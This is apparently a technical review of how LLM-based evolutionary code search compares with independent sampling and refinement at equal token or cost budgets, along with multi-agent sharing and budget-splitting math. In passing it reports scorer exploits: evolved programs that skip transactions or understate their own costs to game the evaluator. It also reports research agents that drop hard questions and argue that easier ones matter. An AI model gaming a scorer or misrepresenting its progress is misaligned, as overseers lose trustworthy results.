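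The calculation assumes that improvements are independent and equally hard. But a model that adds an optimiser will often also let the circles differ in size, so fresh attempts succeed more often than $q^k$. Inheritance can also take more than *k*/*q* attempts, because the last improvements to a good program tend to be the hardest to find.

### When the score hides progress

Building on earlier attempts works only if the score rises with each improvement. If the score stays flat until all *k* improvements are in place, as a pass/fail score does, the attempts are in effect fresh ones at a higher price.

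One contest problem in Xu and colleagues' tests shows how this can happen. Most programs for it failed every test case the search could see, so they tied. FlashEvolve scored zero on the problem in 9 of its 18 runs. In all nine, the first program it kept as its best passed no case, and later failures could not displace it. New attempts kept starting from that program, and the rule for stalled attempts ended each one after two steps. A simpler search that kept revising a single lineage of programs without ever stopping did much better. In one batch, 46% of its programs for this problem were valid, compared with none of FlashEvolve's 198.

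Inheritance can also keep a search stuck with a poor approach. For example, switching from a grid of circles to a better layout may lower the score at first. Best-of-*n* has an advantage here because each attempt can start with a different layout.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers have usually tested evolution by comparing it with the same number of independently sampled programs. Oved and colleagues showed that this favours evolution, because each of its proposals uses more tokens. With gpt-5-mini, a proposal used about 23,000 tokens on average in OpenEvolve, 27,000 in EvoX and 34,000 in AdaEvolve, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Evolutionary proposals used 5.7 times as many tokens on average, ranging from 4.6 times on circle packing to 7.2 times on transaction scheduling.

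The extra tokens come mainly from the prompt, which contains the program being revised and part of the archive. Both grow during the run. Each proposal also takes 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average, because some replies fail and some systems make extra calls to steer the search. Counting model calls instead of proposals barely changes the comparison, because later calls have longer prompts.

Methods that use the same number of tokens can also cost different amounts, because tokens a model writes cost more than tokens it reads, and independent sampling uses mostly written tokens. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 600,000 tokens cost about $6.10 at list prices with best-of-*n* and about $3.60 with a version of ShinkaEvolve, so the same token budget was worth about 1.7 times as much money for best-of-*n*.

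Suppose a written token costs five times as much as a read one. A sample that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 4,000 costs as much as 21,000 read tokens, and a proposal that reads 22,000 and writes 6,000 costs as much as 52,000. The proposal uses 5.6 times as many tokens but costs about 2.5 times as much. At that ratio, building on earlier attempts already beats starting afresh when two improvements are needed. Prompt caching would lower the ratio further.

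### Fresh attempts against evolution at equal cost

Gideoni and colleagues tested each method on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem. All the methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same brief prompts. The budget paid for 500 to 800 steps of ShinkaEvolve, up to 2,000 independent programs, or up to 1,200 programs from the hybrid baseline, which builds on randomly chosen earlier programs.

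Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the hybrid did so on six. Neither baseline selects programs by score, so comparing the two isolates the effect of building on earlier programs. The hybrid did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and the same on three. Building on random working programs thus helped somewhat, and ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate selection added little beyond that. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so the evidence for any single problem is weak.

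On the kissing-number problem in 11 dimensions, all three methods fell far short of the 592 spheres in the arrangement known before AlphaEvolve. Independent sampling and the hybrid reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Models tended to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending the known one, and $20 did not buy enough steps to close the gap.

Oved and colleagues ran a larger comparison by replaying stored searches. For each of their 600 runs, they plotted the best score so far against the total tokens spent. They compared these curves with the expected best score from as many independent samples as could be generated with the same number of tokens, drawing on 8,000 samples per task. For each token budget, they used the split between running more searches in parallel and running longer ones that worked best for evolution, which they found varied with the task, method and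 budget. They also removed the scorer exploits.

With gpt-5-mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%. The team repeated parts of the comparison with two other models, and the table gives the range of evolution's leads across the three systems.

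| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | not tested |
| Cloudcast (data transfer) | −1% to 5% | not tested | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | not tested | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM (request scheduling) | 0% | not tested | 6% to 15% |

Whether evolution helps depends on the model as well as the task. The two mathematical tasks showed the same pattern with both models, but the other three did not. On Cloudcast, evolution's advantage was almost zero with gpt-5-mini and more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Token use can't explain the difference, because evolution's lead with Gemini was nearly as large at equal tokens as at equal proposals. A plausible reason is that gpt-5-mini often writes a good transfer plan in one attempt and Gemini 2.5 Flash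 seldom does, so the number of steps needed also depends on the model.

In circle packing, a 4% lead can cover most of the distance from an obvious answer to a record. A packing 4% below the best known total of 2.635 scores about 2.53, slightly worse than the simple grid's 2.541. More sampling would not have closed the gap quickly, since the final doubling of the number of samples improved the best packing by 0.00%. The comparison stopped when the pool of samples ran out, after 28 to 48 million tokens. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so the team describes its margins as lower bounds.

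### A few revisions against none

Refinement is the cheapest way to build on earlier attempts, because its prompt includes only one or two programs. Xu and colleagues compared it with best-of-*n* and archive-based search on the 40 problems of ALE-Bench, which come from past programming contests where finding an exact solution is impractical. One problem, for example, is to plan the patrol route of a camera car. Each search had 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, could see its results on five public test cases, and submitted one program to be scored on hidden cases. They ran every search three times and recorded their predictions in advance.

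| Search | How it spends the budget | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | Writes each program from scratch | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | Evolves an archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| AIDE | Grows a tree of drafts, fixes and improvements | 47 | 1,429 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve | Runs short refinements, mostly from the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
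| Independent refinement | Runs refinements of six steps, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |

FlashEvolve and independent refinement scored 116 to 158 points above best-of-*n* and a port of ShinkaEvolve that counts all its calls against the same budget. In a separate batch with looser scoring rules, the two refinement searches scored about 200 points above a port of OpenEvolve. Best-of-*n* tested almost twice as many programs as independent refinement but scored lower.

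The advantage came from the first few revisions. Independent refinement discards its program after six steps and starts again, yet it did as well as FlashEvolve, which passes its best program on to later attempts. In a direct comparison, with five runs of each version on the same budget, starting later attempts from the best program added 41 points, which was within the range that chance could produce. On these problems, a model gains from seeing its own test results a few times, but continuing to build on earlier programs after that showed no clear benefit.

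FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-*n* is less secure than it appears from the headline numbers. It led by 4.6 percentage points on CO-Bench, a set of 36 optimisation problems, and by 2.3 on ten contests held after the model's training data ended, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. On the later contests, independent refinement scored slightly below best-of-*n*. Most of FlashEvolve's lead on ALE-Bench came from the ten problems the team had used while developing it, where it led by 260 points, compared with 67 on the other 30. When the team pooled 84 problems from all three sets, FlashEvolve led by 0.65 of the typical spread between runs on the same problem, and the lead remained clear without the ten development problems. Refinement therefore probably helps, but on an unfamiliar problem the benefit may be much smaller than 116 points.

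### Studies that favour evolution

Two studies found larger benefits from inheritance, but neither compared the methods at equal token counts. In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted model queries instead. They asked up to nine models to write heuristics, quick rules for finding good but not perfect solutions, for four problems: admissible sets, two versions of online bin packing, and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. Their simplest search kept only the best heuristic so far, showed it to the model and asked for another. With 500 queries, this search usually beat independent sampling with 10,000.

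The search's advantage is too large to be explained by differences in cost per query. Even if each search query had cost six times as much as an independent one, 500 of them would have cost no more than 3,000 independent ones. The true ratio was probably well below six, since the search's prompts held a single short function and the independent prompts also included a sample function. But evolution had no clear advantage on one of the bin-packing problems, and the simple search's travelling-salesman results varied widely from model to model. The tests also used models from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which probably needed more steps than current models to reach a good heuristic.

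*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) evolved programs that divide the capacity of a simulated 5G cell among services with guaranteed speeds. Each run had 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5. It tested the resulting programs on 200 new sequences of signal conditions, on a scale where a simple fixed rule scores 0% and a policy that always knows the current signal quality scores 100%. Prompting alone reached 16.3%, evolution from scratch 32.1%, and evolution that started from the fixed rule 51.0%.

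The study gave each method the same number of proposals, so prompting alone probably used fewer tokens. But its best score hardly improved after the first few attempts, so more attempts might not have helped much. In a simpler version of the task with two services, none of 144 programs written without feedback beat the best fixed division of capacity, while an evolved program did. A larger caveat is that results varied widely between runs. Prompting alone and evolution from scratch each ran ten times, and the gap between their averages was about as large as the spread within each group.

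The choice of starting program mattered more than the choice between prompting and evolution, and a higher starting score didn't guarantee a better result. On the score used by the search, a simple 40-line program started at 0.204 and evolved to 0.564 on average, while a 134-line program that started at 0.297 reached only 0.394. The reason is unclear because the programs also differed in structure and in the knowledge they contained. Long programs may be harder to revise. If so, the highest-scoring program in an archive isn't always the best parent.

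### Keeping only the best program

A search may benefit from inheritance without needing an archive. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps inheritance and removes almost everything else. Its method asks a model for a batch of 64 or 512 edits to one program. If the best edit scores at least as well as the original, it becomes the program for the next round. Accepting ties lets the search drift to a different program with the same score, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

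A comparison of hill sampling with repeated sampling gave each method the same number of model replies. In this version of repeated sampling, the model always edits the original program, so both methods put one program into each prompt and probably use similar numbers of tokens. On circle packing, hill sampling was clearly better. Its best run used an open model with 20 billion parameters and reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. Hill sampling also found the best result, ahead of AlphaEvolve's, on a problem of Paul Erdős about the smallest possible overlap between a function and its complement. On a third problem, about sums and differences of whole numbers, it did no better than repeated sampling.

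None of the usual features gave a significant advantage when added back on the Erdős problem, and most made the results worse. The features tested were keeping several top programs, choosing diverse ones, showing several programs at once, running separate sub-populations and including each program's output in the next prompt.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. They began with a search that always edits its best program and added the components of OpenEvolve and another system one at a time. They compared 30 designs on three mathematical problems with each of four models, using over three million model replies. No design was reliably the best, and the versions closest to the full OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler ones. All 30 designs build on earlier attempts, so the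 study provides no evidence on starting afresh.

ShinkaEvolve reports the opposite result on circle packing. When Lange and colleagues always edited the best program, the search started strongly but soon stalled, while weighted sampling of parents kept improving. The two findings may be compatible. ShinkaEvolve's tests ran for about 150 evaluations, whereas hill sampling can try 512 edits to the same program before moving on. A batch of that size probably contains some unusual ideas, which can help the search improve again after it stalls. An archive may be more useful when a search can test only a few hundred programs.

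### What else the comparisons changed

The comparisons also differ in how detailed the test feedback is. When Xu and colleagues cut the feedback to the total score and the number of valid cases, independent refinement fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs at the next step, down from 52%. Removing only the error messages lowered the share to 41%. Final scores also fell, by 13 to 42 points, but the team could not distinguish these drops from chance. Detailed feedback speeds up repair, but a search with enough budget may make up for its absence.

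Written comments can matter more where no test exists. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), one model judges another's work and suggests changes. When the system passed on only the judge's numerical score, its result on a plotting benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30.

This kind of feedback helps most when first attempts usually fail. Gideoni and colleagues also tested their baselines on ten machine-learning competitions, where small details in the data meant that programs written in one go almost never ran without errors, so they let both baselines debug each program before scoring it. The hybrid then matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling did so on only two. But on the Erdős problem, showing the model each program's output did not help hill sampling.

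Prompt size explains only part of the weak results of archive-based systems. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, archived programs took up almost half of each prompt the port used to request a new program, and a fifth of these calls produced no testable program. But when the team doubled the port's budget to 1.2 million tokens, the port tested more programs than FlashEvolve had at 600,000 and still scored 108 points lower, with each program improving less on the one before.

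Hints in the prompt can change the result as much as the method does. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, it reached its published result in all three runs with the expert advice in its standard prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice lowered the simple baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for the hybrid. Gideoni's team suspects that the advice corrects mistakes that ShinkaEvolve typically makes and other methods make less often. When each system gets its own prompt, differences in their results therefore partly reflect the prompts.

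Rival systems also tend to run in a simplified form. The ShinkaEvolve port used one model instead of several, and a cruder measure of similarity between programs instead of an embedding model. It also had to use part of its budget to write a first program, which took almost half the budget on one problem, whereas ShinkaEvolve's published runs on ALE-Bench started from strong programs. Gideoni and colleagues had help with their runs from ShinkaEvolve's first author, Robert Lange, and adjusted some of its settings because it was not competitive with the baselines at its defaults. But they limited it to Gemini models and put fewer archive programs in its prompts to save money. These changes could make archive-based search look weaker than it is at its best.

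### Changing the problem instead of the search

The largest improvement in the $20 comparison came from changing what the programs searched for. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function into waves. The goal is to make both stop being negative for good as early as possible, so a smaller bound is better. A candidate function is a weighted sum of standard curves, so an answer is a list of weights.

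Earlier mathematicians and AlphaEvolve had used only the first four curves. With these, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget. Changing the formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

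The team also tested the reverse by limiting the circles in the packing task to a radius of 0.1, although good packings include some of about 0.13. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then stopped at the same total of 2.514. In each case, all the methods could find the best answer that the formulation allowed, but only a person could change the formulation. A few hours of an expert's time may therefore help more than a better search, at least on problems where different methods keep reaching the same result.

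A starting program can restrict a search in the same way. The problem about sums and differences asks for a set of whole numbers that has many more differences than sums. Beck and colleagues took their starting program from earlier work, and it looked only at numbers below 250, while the best known sets are spread over a range that may reach into the millions. All the methods they tried stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. A further run reached 99% with a different model, no starting program, more computing time for each program and a note that good sets are sparse. Because so much changed at once, it isn't clear how much the note contributed.

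In the $20 comparison, ShinkaEvolve and hill sampling both stopped at 1.1095 on this problem. Independent sampling, which had no earlier program to build on, reached 1.1237.

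## Splitting a budget between parallel searches and longer ones

Because a search that builds on earlier programs can get stuck with a poor approach, a user who can afford 1,000 steps has to choose between one long search, ten searches of 100 steps, a hundred of ten, and everything in between. With *k* searches of *t* steps each, the budget is

$$B = k\,t$$

and the user keeps the best program that any of the searches found. More searches give more chances of a good start, and longer ones leave more time for improvements to build up.

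### When to stop a search and start again

Suppose a search succeeds on its tenth step with probability 0.2 and otherwise never succeeds. A single search will fail 80% of the time, however large the budget. If the user stops each search after ten steps and starts another, a success takes five searches on average, or 50 steps. Stopping after 20 steps would raise the average to 90, because every failed search would waste ten more, and stopping after nine would prevent any search from succeeding.

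In general, if *F*(*t*) is the chance that a search has succeeded by step *t*, restarting after every *t* steps costs an average of

$$\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\bigl(1-F(s)\bigr)}{F(t)}$$

steps per success. The top line is the average length of a search that ends at success or at the limit, and 1/*F*(*t*) is the average number of searches.

Restarts help when running times vary widely, with some searches succeeding early and others taking far longer. They make no difference if every step has the same chance of success, since a new search is then as promising as an old one. They slow the search down when it becomes more likely to succeed as it accumulates gains. In the earlier example of four improvements, each with a 10% chance per proposal, an uninterrupted search took 40 proposals on average. Restarting it every ten proposals would raise the average to about 780.

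The best limit depends on *F*, which people seldom know in advance. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, gave a schedule that works without it. The successive searches run for

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

steps. Each stage repeats the whole sequence so far and then adds one search twice as long as the longest. After 31 searches and 80 steps, the schedule has spent 16 steps on each of the lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so no length gets neglected. If the best fixed limit costs ℓ steps on average, this schedule costs at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, and no other schedule fixed in advance can guarantee a better rate of growth.

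The constant matters in practice. In the example above, the schedule would take about 325 steps on average, compared with 50 for a user who knew the right limit. Many of the wasted steps go to searches too short to succeed. A user who knows that no search succeeds in under ten steps can make ten steps the unit, so that the searches run for 10, 10, 20 and so on. This cuts the average to about 70.

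### Forty runs of 200 steps

Evolutionary searches rarely have a clear point at which they succeed, so splits are compared by their expected best score. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved and colleagues did this using the 40 runs of 200 steps that they had recorded for each method and task. They cut every run off at step *t* and calculated the expected best score among *k* runs drawn at random from the 40. They repeated this for every *k* and *t* to find the best split for any budget. The table shows the splits for about 800 proposals, a tenth of the full budget.

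| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (request scheduling) | 4 runs of 196 steps | 36 runs of 22 | 7 runs of 115 |
| Cloudcast (data transfer) | 6 runs of 134 | 5 runs of 162 | 7 runs of 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 runs of 198 | 13 runs of 60 | 19 runs of 40 |

On PRISM, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. The best split also depended on the budget. With all 8,000 proposals available, EvoX did best on PRISM with 32 runs of 60 steps, which used less than a quarter of them. But these choices made little difference. EvoX's expected score was 26.254 with a single full-length run and 26.256 with forty.

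Scorer exploits also distort the map, because a split with more parallel runs is more likely to include one. For AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling, 19 random runs have a 73% chance of including the program that exploits the scorer by skipping 297 transactions, while four runs have a 19% chance.

The ranking of methods also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run and first with forty, because its best score rose by 53% while AdaEvolve's rose by only 6%. EvoX's top program understated its own costs, so this exploit may explain part of the reversal. The Heilbronn problem gives cleaner evidence because its evaluator checks the output directly. AdaEvolve led 3.039 to 2.955 with one run, and EvoX led 3.523 to 3.498 with forty. EvoX's lead is small, and one lucky run can decide it, because each forty-run score is the best of the forty runs. Most papers on these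 systems compare methods on one to three runs, which is too few to establish a ranking.

The budget in these splits is measured in proposals. Because prompts grow during a run, a budget measured in tokens would favour a larger number of shorter runs. Drawing the map also takes all 8,000 proposals, just to find the best way to split 800. Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict the best split without the map.

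### Larger batches or more rounds

A search that keeps only its best program, as hill sampling does, also has to split its budget between the number of variations in each batch (*N*) and the number of rounds (*T*). In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) tried every split in powers of two for budgets of up to 512 model calls, with ten runs of each. They used small open models, Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The three geometry problems they tested were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem, and placing 16 points to minimize the ratio of the longest distance between any two points to the shortest.

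With the score *s* scaled so that 1 is the best published result, the remaining gap roughly followed

$$\log(1-s) = \beta_0 + a\log T + b\log N + c\,\log T\,\log N$$

The best split depends on the last term. If *c* is near zero, rounds and batch size act separately, and the budget should go to whichever has the stronger effect. If *c* is clearly negative, increasing either one makes the other more valuable, and a balanced split works best.

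For Qwen3-8B on the point-placing task, *c* was −0.106. With 512 calls, the fitted formula gives a score of about 0.96 for 15 rounds of 33 variations, against 0.91 for a single batch of 512 and 0.85 for 512 rounds of one. For the same model on circle packing, *c* was only −0.027, and the formula gives 0.98 for anything from 161 rounds of three to 512 rounds of one, so any split in that range should work about equally well. The formula may not apply to other tasks.

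The team's explanation is that each task has one family of algorithms that works well, and that the model proposes it more often on some tasks than on others. When the model rarely proposes it, a large batch is more likely to include at least one program that uses it, which later rounds can then refine. Most circle-packing runs eventually found the right family, numerical optimisation.

### Letting results decide the split

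Even with the best split, luck mattered a lot. When Xing and colleagues ran ten identical searches of 512 rounds with Qwen3-8B, all did well on circle packing, but several stalled at low scores on each of the other two problems. Their remedy, BaSE, runs ten searches in parallel and treats them as slot machines in a bandit problem. One of its rules, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for how well each search will do next, draws a random number from each distribution, and gives the next call to the search with the highest draw. Promising searches get most of the calls, but uncertain ones still get some.

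Across eight combinations of model and task, BaSE scored 12.3% higher on average than the best of three island-based systems (OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve). That figure uses whichever of three bandit rules did best on each combination, so it slightly overstates the gain. Thompson sampling alone gained 10.9%. Giving the ten searches equal turns gained 5.6%, so about half of the benefit came from not relying on one search.

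The rest came entirely from the Heilbronn problem, where runs varied most. On the other six combinations, equal turns did slightly better than Thompson sampling. The bandit's Heilbronn scores also had wide margins of error, such as 0.87 ± 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. A bandit is therefore most useful when only some searches get stuck. Its advantage in speed was clearer. On the point-placing task, a bandit rule reliably reached a score of 0.95 after 92 steps, compared with 132 when the next search was chosen at random and 485 for a single search. Between five and 20 searches usually worked best, and 50 left too little of the budget for each.

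No allocation rule can supply ideas that the model never generates. Llama-3.1-8B was so weak on the Heilbronn problem that OpenEvolve produced no valid answer in 512 calls, and even the best bandit rule reached only 0.44.

BaSE fixes the number of searches at the start. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduced adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), which lets the number grow as results come in. AB-MCTS arranges all attempts in a tree, with the task at the root, fresh answers branching from the root, and revisions branching from the answers they revise. For every new call, the algorithm starts at the root and chooses between writing another fresh answer and moving to an existing one. It makes this choice by Thompson sampling too, with draws based on the scores so far. If it moves to an existing answer, it chooses in the same way between writing a new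 revision of that answer and moving to one of its earlier revisions.

Suppose the first three fresh answers to a problem score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and two revisions of the third score 0.82 and 0.81. The revisions have barely improved, while the fresh answers have varied a lot, so AB-MCTS's random draw has a fair chance of picking another fresh answer next. If the revisions had scored 0.88 and 0.93, the algorithm would probably have kept revising. One task can therefore end up with a broad, shallow tree and another with a narrow, deep one, without anyone choosing *k* and *t*. On coding and engineering tasks, AB-MCTS beat both repeated sampling and standard tree search. Like other searches that build on earlier answers, it needs scores that reflect partial progress.

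### Agents that share findings while they search

Parallel searches can also exchange results before they finish. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), several copies of one agent work on the same task in a shared workspace, with no assigned roles and no leader. Each agent claims a slot, declares an approach that differs from those already claimed, and then posts its findings and failures to a common log. Each agent is instructed to adopt another's approach only after a clearly better measured result, and to keep one variation of its own.

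The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid-world games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls. Each game has between six and ten levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that seldom finishes these games alone, played the 25 public ones. (Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve them easily, which would have left no room for a difference.)

| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
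|---|---|---|
| Games solved, best of the independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved, communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |
| Output tokens those agents use, relative to the team | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |

Park and colleagues summarise this as *k* communicating agents matching about 4*k* independent ones. The exact multiple is uncertain. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games in any trial, and single agents solved two of those four just once each in 64 trials per game. One more success on each of those two games would have cut the number of independent agents needed to match a team from 33 to about 21. The evidence that communication helped is stronger. On the game LP85, 65% of the five-agent teams succeeded, while none of the 64 single agents did.

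A simple model shows where the gain could come from. Suppose a task consists of *m* stages, and agent *i* needs time $X_{ij}$ to get through stage *j*. The first independent agent to finish, and a team that shares every completed stage, take

$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i X_{ij}$$

For independent agents to finish quickly, one of them must be quick at every stage, whereas a team that shares its progress can rely on a different agent at each stage. If a task has eight stages, and each takes an agent ten steps on average with the same chance of success at every moment, one agent needs 80 steps on average. The fastest of five independent agents needs about 50, and a team of five needs 16.

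In this model the team's total work, five times 16, equals the 80 steps of a single agent, so sharing saves time but no tokens compared with one long search. In the experiments, the single long search did worse than in the model, probably because it gets stuck in a way the model leaves out. On LP85, one agent given the whole team's budget never exceeded a 10% success rate. On another game, SB26, the team solved 15% of trials, independent agents about 8% and the single long search none. An agent with a different approach that picks up the team's findings gets some of the benefit of a restart without losing progress.

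Sharing uses tokens up front, because agents have to read and write messages. Independent agents did better while each had used fewer than about 400,000 output tokens. Five agents splitting one agent's budget did worse than a single agent working alone with all of it.

The gain also disappears when agents can't measure progress, because the task then has a single stage and the two formulas above are identical. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, comes close to this case, since the official tests run only after the agent has finished and earlier checks often cover only part of the task. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, against 62.4% for the better of two independent agents and 52.5% for one alone. The first two results differ by less than two tasks, with no sign that communication helped.

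When a numerical score was available throughout, the logs show agents building on one another's ideas. One task was to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. An agent proposed placing each tile where it touches the most tiles already in place, but its version was slow and barely changed the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea using only the first agent's message and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each tile. A third also counted contact with the walls. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and 0.894 for the previous record.

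Another task was to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. Over 96 hours, four communicating agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes. The smallest program from independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best human one was 2,461. Late in the run, one agent's program was 1,993 bytes, while the team's best was 1,970. A system that kept only the best program would have discarded the larger one. The agent combined its design with part of the leading one and reached 1,959 bytes, and another agent then removed two more bytes.

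### The Station

The Station, an open-source environment, lets agents share work for much longer and gives them more freedom. Agents built on models from several companies choose their own research directions, with no central program assigning the work. They run experiments and publish papers in an internal library that the others can read and build on. *The Station* (2025) reported a packing of 32 circles whose radii sum to 2.93957, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's 2.93794.

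Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, ran the Station on 12 problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. It went beyond the earlier literature on five problems:

- a new infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction within a finite grid of points
- new exact arrangements of 604 spheres for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, the same number as the record from the agents' website described earlier
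- a record for a discretised Kakeya needle problem, which asks how little area a set of thin shapes pointing in different directions can cover
- a record for the sign uncertainty problem, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform
- a much better lower bound for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem

The agents also found new infinite families for Book Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that any large enough network must contain. They supplied theorems explaining why their constructions work, and a mathematician can extend a theorem more easily than a list of coordinates. We can't tell from these records how much the sharing contributed, because teams organised very differently have also produced results. Google (2026) reported that teams of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science by criticising and revising one another's work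 over hours or days.

The Station has done well on tasks without a clear score, where Park and colleagues' results suggest that sharing should fail. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six agents the research questions of three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and cut off internet access. A model then checked how many of the findings appeared in the agents' final reports. The Station recovered 62.7% on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates tasks to others, recovered 15.4% with the same total experiment time, and AI Scientist-v2, a system with a central controller, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. These systems differ from the Station in their models and organisation as well as in what they share, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of sharing alone.

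Without a score, the usual danger was that agents would stop too soon. They tended to abandon a hard question for an easier one and then argue that the easier one mattered. Du and Chung therefore added a supervising agent that keeps each of the others on its chosen direction for a minimum period, and regular pauses in which agents reassess their work. Removing both lowered recovery on one task from 75.8% to 57.9%. The minimum period is the opposite of a restart rule, and it suits research where a direction may show nothing for a long time before it produces results.

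### When agents converge on one idea

Sharing can also make parallel searches redundant, because agents that read the same log and adopt the same leading program may end up doing the same work. Park and colleagues model this by dividing the agents into *g* groups whose members duplicate one another, so the team's speed depends on *g* instead of the number of agents. In the eight-stage example, five agents in two groups would need 40 steps each instead of 16. If all five duplicated one another, they would need 80 steps each, the same as one agent working alone, and would use five times as much compute. Correlated attempts in plain sampling have a similar effect, but here the agents create some of the correlation themselves by sharing.

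Parallel agents can duplicate work even when they try to avoid it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examined a run of the CORAL system in which four agents rewrote an XML-parsing library in assembly language while sharing their attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents built the same two features from equivalent starting points, and the second version of each feature did not improve the best score. In the first case, neither agent could yet see the other's attempt. In the second, one agent had posted a claim to the feature, but the other would have learned of it only by rereading the right note. The paper's remedy is an advising agent that assigns each of the others its next piece of work.

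*Ask on Demand* (2026) points out that summaries written in advance for a shared log may leave out details another agent later needs, and that one misleading entry can reach every agent. Its method keeps the agents' searches separate and lets an agent request specific evidence from another's history to answer a concrete question. Agents learn less from one another this way, but their searches stay more independent, which is what makes a second agent worth running.

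## Many cheap attempts or a few careful ones

Most comparisons so far kept the model fixed and varied how a search used it. A user also chooses which model writes the attempts and how long it works on each, so the same dollar can buy a hundred quick attempts or a single careful one.

### The cost of one success

Suppose an attempt costs *c* to produce and *v* to check, and succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before. The user pays *c* + *v* for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the user is back at the start with the same expected spending ahead. If *S* is the expected spending up to the first success, then

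$$S = (c+v) + (1-p)\,S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{c+v}{p}$$

Suppose a weak model costs one cent per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, while a strong one costs a dollar and succeeds 60% of the time. If checking is free, the weak model costs $0.50 per success and the strong one $1.67. The weak model is cheaper because the strong one succeeds 30 times as often but costs 100 times as much per attempt.

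| Cost of one check | Weak model, per success | Strong model, per success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.50 | $1.67 |
| 1 cent | $1.00 | $1.68 |
| 2.4 cents | $1.70 | $1.71 |
| 10 cents | $5.50 | $1.83 |
| $1 | $50.50 | $3.33 |

The weak model needs 50 checks per success and the strong one fewer than two, so every extra cent on the check adds 50 cents to the weak model's bill and less than two cents to the strong one's. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even price of a check, with subscripts *w* for weak and *s* for strong:

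$$v^* = \frac{p_w c_s - p_s c_w}{p_s - p_w}$$

Here it is about 2.4 cents. A person paid $30 an hour earns that in about three seconds, so the weak model is cheaper only if a computer does the checking.

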